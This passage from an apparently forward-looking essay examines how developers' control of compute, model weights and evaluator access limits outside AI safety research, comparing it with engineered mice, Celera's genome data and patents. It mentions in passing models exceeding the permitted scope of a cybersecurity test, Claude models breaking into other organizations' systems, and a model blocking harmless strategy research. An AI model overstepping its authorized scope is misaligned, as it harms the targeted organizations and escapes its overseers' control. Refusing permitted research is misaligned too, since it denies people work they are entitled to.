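|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

A three-month delay would thus give insiders a 1.4-fold advantage in June 2028 but a 20-fold advantage less than a year later. The forecast is speculative, and according to the post, the table probably exaggerates the gap because AI will help less with much of the outsiders' work than with software research.

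The post predicts that frontier models will become more expensive to use as they take up more chips, but says outsiders could cover the cost if developers sold access without a markup. Philanthropists could spend billions of dollars, and could invest in compute beforehand to protect themselves against rising prices. However, "without a markup" can mean two very different prices. For the $100,000 worth of model use in the earlier example, it could mean the $15,000 that Anthropic spends on serving the team or, if all its chips are busy, the $100,000 that another customer would have paid. Anthropic would be subsidizing the researchers if it charged the lower price, while the higher price would give them no discount.

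Readers who work in safety disagreed with the post about safeguards. One commented that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, even with the older Claude Opus 4.8. Another, from Forethought, said that Fable often blocked strategy research that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through problems. A commenter knew of programs that relax cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, but of none that relax the limits on AI research. According to another comment, Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive their developers, had no access to Fable without those limits.

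One commenter distinguished between using a model as a research assistant and studying it. A team that needs an assistant mostly wants the most capable model with the fewest refusals. A team studying the model's behavior also needs to train it and look at its internals, so tuning matters far more to that team than the post's ranking suggests.

The same commenter expected developers to protect themselves by building safer ways to share these tools, since employees can also steal or misuse a model. If a company already has to guard against thousands of employees, giving the same restricted tools to a fifth as many outsiders might not add much risk.

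### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has been able to compare Anthropic's internal models with its public ones. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The main result, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

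Both factors fall within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), and they describe the speed of progress, not the distance between internal and public models. With the internal models included, Mythos no longer looks like a single jump in otherwise steady progress. Someone who sees only the public models could still argue that it was one, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore lacked both the best models and the data they needed to judge how fast AI was advancing.

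METR's report also suggests how long outsiders wait for new models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October. The first was still unreleased when METR published its report on November 5, so outsiders were at least three months behind, near the lower end of the range in *Model access for third-parties*. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and an individual's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

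METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that bottlenecks will tightly limit capability research in the near term, though METR was not confident in the finding. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of METR's report. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

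The barrier here was secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

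### Short tests and shared connections

Evaluators who test a model before release usually have to finish by the launch date. Some said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited the number of requests.

Suppose such a connection handles ten conversations a minute and five teams share it equally. Each team can run about 60,000 conversations in three weeks, but only 8,640 in three days. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a team with three weeks is almost certain to see this, while a team with three days has a 58 percent chance. More money or AI labor would not speed up the connection, though cheap labor could help the team find situations where the failure is more common.

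Larger tests of cybersecurity skills use so much compute that some evaluators could no longer afford to build them. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder benchmark based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive told Axios that the company would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

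Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short tests, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all arose because developers give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

Some evaluators get unusually deep access. METR (2026) received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its test and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, but each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report (Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*).

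The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how depending on a developer for access can affect a report. OpenAI first planned for researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to spend two days at its offices. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they pointed out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

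The researchers also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they had AI agents analyze much of it. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

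### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Reuters' sources said that earlier in the negotiations, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one person familiar with the talks.

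A week later, Anthropic announced three levels of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may make redactions. The third level adds access similar to an employee's.

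Only METR has reached the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space, and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

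SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn its models and establish a working relationship with it. Evaluators gain access partly by earning the trust of the company they examine, which gives them a reason not to upset it early on.

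Evaluators' financial ties to developers raise a similar concern. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free, including for some of its own research and engineering (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will be paid to evaluate Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it from the inside.

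Even with good access terms, evaluators do not have enough time to read everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. It said the organizations could use some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment required. The terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by thezvi.

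| Organization | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
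| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

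Critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack chats (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff have to notify OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning its promise.

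OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, and that it expects to work more closely with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR proposed. Thezvi reports that METR wanted a broad survey of misbehavior, and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

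### Rent-seeking or other motives?

None of these disputes involves a developer trying to collect rent from safety researchers by charging a high price and selling access to anyone who pays it. METR gets access free of charge, OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the compute for their tests, and Anthropic pays Faculty. Safety researchers who use the models as ordinary customers do pay the developers' usual margins, but their protests were not about the price.

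Developers can, however, ask for something other than money, such as approval rights, confidentiality or a milder tone. METR and Redwood's comments on the Hugging Face report are the clearest evidence that evaluators make such concessions. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, some readers argued that evaluators should keep special access secret, because the developer might otherwise face requests from many other groups. Others replied that a developer can easily refuse, and that the public needs to know when safeguards get in the way of an evaluation.

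There is more evidence that developers restrict access to protect their future profits. The ban on competing products is openly meant to do this. The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working with more than one developer at a time, which would protect trade secrets but hardly reduce misuse. Even so, METR as an organization now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Developers also have real security reasons for limiting access. In August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI planned stricter monitoring and clearer stopping rules for outside tests. The Hugging Face attack also began during a safety evaluation, so developers have good reason to worry about how such tests are run.

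Fear of competition could explain why Anthropic weakened Fable's help for rival developers, but not why Apollo got no exemption from the same limits, since Apollo doesn't compete in building frontier models. Anthropic may have worried that others would misuse an exemption, or it may not have set up a process for granting one.

Testing whether a developer hides embarrassing findings requires an evaluation that could seriously embarrass it. METR's report on Anthropic's speed was a weak test, because investors might welcome news that a company about to sell shares is improving its models twice as fast. METR is now investigating how Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, which is a harder test. The narrow scope of the assessments at OpenAI may have other causes too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the same week OpenAI announced the assessments,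 California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A company facing such a lawsuit has a legal reason to control what its employees tell outsiders.

In the four-step argument, owners of scarce inputs both exclude researchers and charge them for access. The events of 2026 are much stronger evidence of exclusion than of charging. A larger grant could have bought evaluators more compute, but it could not have given AISI access to a model that was off limits to foreign organizations, or put an OpenAI employee on Apollo's approved list.

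## What happened when other research inputs had owners?

The disputes of 2026 don't show how much safety research the developers' restrictions prevented, because nobody can count the studies outsiders would otherwise have done. Economists have come closer to such a count in biology, where some owners gave up control of a research input on a known date, and others controlled some inputs while very similar ones stayed free. Economists could therefore compare the research done with and without an owner's control.

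### Engineered mice

Medical researchers study cancer and other diseases in mice with altered genes. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes three technologies for making these mice. Knock-out deletes a gene, Onco inserts one that makes the mouse prone to a disease such as cancer, and Cre-lox turns a gene off in one kind of tissue. All three had patents, but the University of Utah never enforced its Knock-out patent against other researchers, and the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory supplied Knock-out mice at roughly the cost of providing them.

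The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two patents and demanded that researchers get a license. They had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit how they shared mice with colleagues, and give it a share of the revenue from any product they developed. Even a scientist who had made his own mouse at a European university had to fill out a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for one, according to The Scientist's *Ongoing battle over transgenic mice*. Developing a different mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe DuPont's patents.

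DuPont relaxed these terms in two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and one for Onco mice in July 1999. The second took four years to negotiate, according to *Managing Innovation*, a publication of the law firm Fenwick. Academics then needed only a short form and a free license. Under NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, DuPont kept its right to earn money from commercial uses.

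Researchers who use a new mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it. Murray and colleagues counted citations to 2,171 such papers, 130 of them about Cre-lox or Onco mice. They compared the change in citations to these 130 papers after the agreements with the change for papers about other mice, adjusting for each paper's age. In this draft of the study, the agreements raised yearly citations by 30 percent. The effect grew from 22 percent in the first few years to 43 percent later.

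The two kinds of mice responded differently:

| | Cre-lox mice | Onco mice |
|---|---|---|
| Access before the agreement | Very limited | Available from the Jackson Laboratory, against DuPont's wishes |
| All citations | +47% | +27% |
| Citations in basic research journals | +120% | No significant change |
| Citations in applied research journals | No change | +57% |

Researchers could already get Onco mice, but DuPont might sue them or claim part of their revenue if they used the mice for applied work. The agreement removed that threat for academics, and applied research grew. With Cre-lox mice, the main obstacle was getting them, and basic research grew once that became easy.

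Most of the new work came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the paper before rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent increase among earlier users could be due to chance. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that a laboratory with an unusual idea will hesitate to pay a lot upfront for an experiment that may lead nowhere, so restrictions did the most harm to research that had not yet started.

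The exact percentages are uncertain because only 28 of the papers were about Cre-lox mice and citations are a rough measure of research. Some of the scientists who took up these mice would otherwise have worked on something else, so total research may have risen by less than the citations suggest.

An owner might object that free access discourages people from creating such inputs. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This only partly answers the objection, because academics made many of the mice, while DuPont had paid for the underlying technology. The study can't show whether DuPont would have developed Cre-lox if it had expected to give academics free access.

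The agreements also left companies facing the risk of patent disputes. In 2003, the cancer researcher Lewis Chodosh said that a competitor of DuPont had refused to test its drug in his mice because it feared such a dispute (The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice*).

### Genes first sequenced by Celera

Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. The public project posted its results online within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled the data on each of these genes by contract until the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

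*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) describes Celera's terms for using its data. Anyone could look at the data if they promised not to pass it on or use it commercially. Academics could use it in non-commercial research for free. Larger institutions paid for access to the database, reportedly $5 million to $15 million a year for drug companies and $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory for universities. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a license. The drug companies knew the same data would be public within two years, but they paid because, according to Celera's head, Craig Venter, "they didn't want to wait for it."

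Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

But the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams accounted for how many papers researchers had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers shrank from about 40 percent to 15 percent of the average, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 38 to 23 percent. She estimates from several comparisons that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

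The most convincing comparison is among Celera's own genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. Researchers were soon publishing about as many papers per year on the second group as on the first, but the share of genes linked to a disease or another trait stayed lower in the second group. These results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year of Celera's control and never making it up.

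These estimates have the same weakness as the mouse study, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead. They also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and research on all genes may have started earlier as a result.

### Patents on genes

Celera used contracts, but patents were the more common way to own a gene. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

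Sampat and Williams linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to the scientific work and investment that followed. Using the unsuccessful applications makes the comparison fairer, because somebody had considered those genes worth patenting too. Comparing patented genes with all other genes would have hidden any harm from the patents, since patented genes were already more valuable before they had patents. In Celera's case, a simple comparison exaggerated the harm because the restricted genes were less promising.

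An average effect close to zero shows that ownership alone need not reduce research, even in the field where Celera's control apparently did. A few patents could still have done serious harm.

### Patents that courts struck down

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) studies inventions from many industries, using decisions by the US appeals court that handles patent cases. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges strike down patents more often than others, so whether an owner keeps a patent depends partly on luck. This let Galasso and Schankerman separate the effect of losing a patent from differences between strong and weak patents. Their sample contains 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents between 1983 and 2008, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2013). About 40 percent of the decisions removed protection (IPdigIT,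 *Do patent rights facilitate or impede cumulative innovation*, 2014).

When a court struck down a patent, later patents cited it about 50 percent more often on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new inventions and not from publicity about the case. But for most patents, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. It also came entirely from more small firms building on large firms' patents.

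In Galasso and Schankerman's model, a patent can either block or encourage later work. Suppose improving an invention costs $60 million, and the improvement is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $70 million. Two firms could develop it, and both know its value, but the owner of the original patent does not. The owner offers one of them a license at a fixed price, and does best by asking for $40 million. The firm accepts only if the improvement is worth $100 million, so the improvement happens half the time.

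Without the original patent, neither firm needs permission, but each worries that the other will patent the improvement first. In the model, at least one of them develops the improvement about 72 percent of the time, so the patent reduces innovation. But if the chance of the higher value is 20 percent, the owner asks for only $10 million and the improvement is always developed, compared with 58 percent of the time without a patent. The patent helps in this case because the firm with the license doesn't have to fear a rival.

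The patents in these court cases were unusually valuable, so the 50 percent figure does not apply to patents in general. Removing a patent after the invention exists also differs from never granting it, because the inventor may have done the work in the hope of getting one.

### Do many owners cause underuse?

In 1998, the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents could create an "anticommons" in biomedical research, in which people use a resource too little because many owners can each block its use. A new treatment, for example, might need licenses from a dozen patent holders, any of whom could stop it by refusing. The opposite happens on a shared pasture, where people graze too many animals because nobody can keep others off.

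If each negotiation has a 95 percent chance of success, a project that needs one license will probably go ahead, but one that needs 10 has only a 60 percent chance, and one that needs 20 has a 36 percent chance. The owners' separate markups, which Cournot analyzed, would reduce the number of projects further.

The evidence for this claim is mixed. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents blocked later work only in fields where many firms own the pieces of a complex technology, as Heller and Eisenberg's argument predicts. But Heller and Eisenberg had biomedical research in mind, and gene patents had little effect on average. In surveys of academic biomedical researchers published in 2005 and 2007, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen also found that patents seldom stopped a project. Refusals to share research materials were more common.

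The surveys may miss some of the harm, since researchers can't report projects they never considered, and most of the gain in the mouse study came from newcomers. DuPont and Celera each apparently held back research as a single owner, so research can suffer even without an anticommons, though an anticommons can make matters worse.

### Why the results differ

Owners can block research more easily by withholding a mouse or a dataset than by holding a patent, which scientists can often ignore. A US patent has to describe publicly how the invention works, and an owner who wants to stop a laboratory from using it has to find out about the use and go to court. Companies rarely take academics to court, according to BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing*, which gives a widely used method of copying DNA as an example. By contrast, researchers who wanted a particular Cre-lox mouse had to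 get it from somebody who had one, and Celera's users had to accept a contract before they saw the data. This control over access probably explains much of the difference between Celera's genes and patented ones.

Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial work, but Williams suggests that uncertainty about the terms discouraged them. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped their research would have commercial uses and couldn't tell where free academic use ended.

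Companies also had trouble negotiating with Celera. A company could protect itself against hold-up by agreeing on a license before it invested, but Williams cites a study in which only 23 percent of licenses in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed that early. To negotiate an early license, the company would have had to tell Celera its idea, and Celera could then have developed the product itself.

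The harm from restricted access also depends on the alternatives. A scientist who could answer a question with a Knock-out mouse lost little when DuPont restricted Cre-lox mice. Williams interprets Walsh, Cho and Cohen's surveys as suggesting that scientists who can't get data, software or other materials often switch to another project. Society then loses the difference in value between the two projects, which may be small or very large.

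### How chips and frontier weights compare

| | DuPont's mice | Celera's data | Patented genes | Chips | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers use it without the owner's consent? | Sometimes | Only by breaking a contract | Often | No | No |
| Can users make copies? | Yes, by breeding | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if they have the file |
| What is the alternative? | Knock-out mice, or 18 months of work | Public data within two years | Often none for a particular gene | Another provider's chips | Open-weight models |
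| Does one team's use leave less for others? | Hardly | No | No | Yes | No |

Frontier weights most resemble Cre-lox mice and Celera's data, the two inputs whose owners apparently did the most harm to research. A developer has stricter control than DuPont had. DuPont had to supply live mice for scientists to use, and scientists then bred the mice and passed them on. The Jackson Laboratory openly defied DuPont's license for Onco mice from 1992. A developer can let researchers prompt a model without giving them the weights, so researchers cannot copy the weights.

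The bargaining problems are similar too. A safety team that wants to study a model's internals has to tell the developer what it is looking for, and the developer may not like the idea. The team is also usually much smaller than the developer, and Galasso and Schankerman found that patents blocked later work only when the owner was large. Unclear terms discouraged Celera's users, and unclear terms such as Anthropic's ban on competing products can discourage safety researchers too.

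But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of opening frontier weights to everyone. Stolen weights might be dangerous in a way that a mouse outside DuPont's control is not. Open-weight models may also be better substitutes than biologists had, at least for studying failures that frontier models share. On the other hand, delayed access may do more lasting damage in AI, because a frontier model may be obsolete by the time outsiders can examine it, whereas Celera's genes were still worth studying in 2003.

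Chips have little in common with any of these inputs. Once a gene's sequence was public, every laboratory could use it at the same time, but an hour of chip time used for one experiment is unavailable for another. Renting chips also causes fewer bargaining problems, because cloud providers can charge the same price whatever the experiment is. The biological studies are therefore almost no help in estimating how much research a lower chip price would bring.

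In all of these cases, skilled people were scarce, and scientists who took up a newly available mouse often had to drop other work. With near-free research labor, a safety laboratory could start studying a newly available AI model without dropping other projects, provided it had enough chips. More of the increase in work on that model would then add to total research instead of replacing other work, so restricting access would prevent more research than it did in biology.

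## What would widen access to the scarce inputs?

Developers could freely share copies of frontier model weights, but each chip-hour for a safety laboratory has to come from another user or a new chip. Some remedies therefore add chips or reserve them for safety research, some limit owners' power to refuse access, and others help safety laboratories pay for access.

| Aim | Remedies | Who bears the cost at first |
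|---|---|---|
| More supply for safety research | Public computing centers, minimum shares of developers' compute | Taxpayers, or developers and their customers |
| Less exclusion | Legal access for evaluators, licenses on fair terms | Developers |
| More money for safety buyers | Grants, a tax on chips, investments that gain when chip prices rise | Funders, or chip owners |

### Where grant money goes

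A grant lets a safety laboratory offer more for a scarce input than it could earn from its research. The main objection is that the money may end up with the input's owners.

Suppose all users together spend $1 billion a year on a fixed number of chips, and safety laboratories account for $10 million of that. Funders then give the laboratories another $10 million to spend on chips, and everyone else spends as much as before. The chip price rises by 1 percent. Chip owners collect an extra $10 million, the full amount of the grant, but the laboratories still get 98 percent more chip-hours because other users get slightly fewer.

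Grants work less well when safety laboratories are the main buyers of an input, such as a specialized testing service. The table shows what happens when grants double the laboratories' spending.

| Safety laboratories' share of the market | Supply | Price | What the laboratories get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fixed | +1% | +98% |
| 100% | Grows 1% for each 1% rise in price | +41% | +41% |
| 100% | Fixed | +100% | No change |

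A single seller can take a grant more directly, by raising its price. In the earlier example, a team could pay $20,000 to study a closed model, and providing access cost the developer $5,000. If a funder gives the team another $30,000 and the developer knows it, the developer can raise its price from $20,000 to $50,000 for the same study. A funder could avoid this by agreeing with the developer on a price for many teams before announcing the grants.

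Something similar has happened with scientists, whose numbers also grow slowly. In 1998, the economist Austan Goolsbee found that much of the US government's spending on research went into higher pay for scientists and engineers. He calculated that estimates ignoring this could overstate the benefits of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. Near-free research labor would reduce the share of funding that goes into higher salaries, but more could then go into higher chip prices.

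Giving a laboratory compute instead of cash avoids bidding up the price only if the compute doesn't come from the market where the laboratory would have bought it. When a cloud provider donates idle chip-hours, the laboratory gets all of them whatever the market price is. But a funder that buys chip-hours to give away bids up the price just as the laboratory would have. Free access to a model is easier to give because it takes only staff time and the chips that run the model.

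A tax on chips could recover some of the leaked money. The economist Charles Jones raised the idea in 2025, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If a chip-hour costs $2 to supply and scarcity has pushed its price to $5, a $1 tax comes out of the owner's $3 rent. Users still pay $5, because the number of chips and bidders hasn't changed, and the government can spend the dollar on safety research. But the rent also attracts new supply, so the tax could make chips scarcer in later years and hurt the laboratories it is meant to help.

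### Insuring funders against higher chip prices

A funder who expects to buy compute later can hold an investment that gains value when compute gets more expensive. Philanthropists call this mission hedging. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 today and a funder sets aside $10 million to buy chip-hours in two years. If the price rises in the meantime, the investment's gains would help cover the increase.

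| Price in two years | Chip-hours if the funder holds cash | Chip-hours if the investment tracks the chip price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 million | 5 million |
| $2 | 5 million | 5 million |
| $4 | 2.5 million | 5 million |

The hedge makes the amount of research predictable, but it lowers the average cost of compute only if the funder foresees a price rise that the market has missed. It is most valuable if funders need more chips when chips are expensive, for example because cheap AI labor has made each chip-hour of safety research more productive.

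Finding an investment that tracks the price of chip time is difficult. A contract for future chip time comes closest, but the provider may fail to deliver. Buying chips is another option, but they lose value when better ones appear. The value of Nvidia shares depends on the company's profits, and a memory shortage like the one in 2026 can make chip time more expensive while memory makers receive most of the gain. A safety funder that owns shares in AI companies also profits from faster AI development, which could affect its judgment or its reputation. No hedge helps if a developer refuses to give access.

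### Public compute

Governments can buy chips and give researchers time on them. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation, offering time on government supercomputers and resources donated by companies. Its first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in model credits for work that included safety and evaluations. By 2025, the pilot had supported several hundred research teams in many fields.

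Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That month, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. It offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing donated by Amazon, so a team could get compute without spending its grant to buy it at the market price.

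These programs are small compared with the developers. If all of Isambard-AI's chips ran all year, they would supply about 48 million chip-hours, worth about $95 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is about a seventh of what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year at the rate estimated earlier, and Isambard-AI also serves medicine, climate science and other fields. Public chips are enough for many experiments on open-weight models, but researchers cannot run a closed model on them unless its developer agrees.

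Another objection is that public purchases may not add to the world's supply. If Nvidia has already sold every chip it can get made, a government that buys 5,000 chips takes them from other buyers and still pays Nvidia's full margin. Safety researchers gain if they get time on those chips that a commercial user would have had. Governments add more to supply in the long run by making it easier to build chip factories and power connections, though most of the extra chips would go to commercial users.

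### Reserving part of a developer's compute

Developers already own far more chips than any public program, so a promise to use some of them for safety could matter more than a new computing center. In the best-known promise, made in July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the 20 percent, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

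The pledge had no outside auditor. Even if OpenAI had kept it, its share of the company's compute would have shrunk as the company added chips, because the wording based the amount on what OpenAI had at the time. If a company pledges 20,000 of its 100,000 chips and then grows to 1 million chips, the pledge covers only 2 percent of them.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the AI Futures Project, proposes a legal minimum instead. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research.

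Companies would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code of everything they ran on this compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals, so auditors would not have to decide whether each project is really safety research. Publication would also give outside researchers results that a developer might otherwise keep to itself.

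The drawback is that companies may keep their most important code out of experiments they have to publish. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the safety research less relevant to the models people use. They would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

The 70 percent minimum could also help outside safety teams. If developers sold more use of their models, the price would probably fall. But cheaper prompts would not let a team train a model or access its internals, and a rule that covers only a developer's own safety work would not require developers to give outsiders any compute. Lawmakers could let developers meet part of the minimum by donating compute to independent laboratories.

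### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

A developer that reserves more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares how much risk each choice removes per unit of service that customers lose.

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety, and its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of control over AI, is:

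P = 1 − e^(−H)

Taking compute from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays each more capable model, which gives safety researchers more time before it arrives. In the main example, a unit of safety compute therefore removes 25 percent more danger when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for any chips that become available once capability research is finished.

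The second delay decides which source is cheaper. Gan assumes that the value of customer service grows with the square root of compute. If customers have a share *i* of compute just before the takeoff ends and a share *j* just after, the value of their service jumps by:

√(j/i) − 1

The table uses *i* = 35.2 percent, the share of compute customers keep if a constant 14.8 percent safety share comes entirely out of theirs.

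| Customers' share after the takeoff | Jump in service value | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (they can't use any of the freed chips) | 13% | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 34% | Both cost the same |
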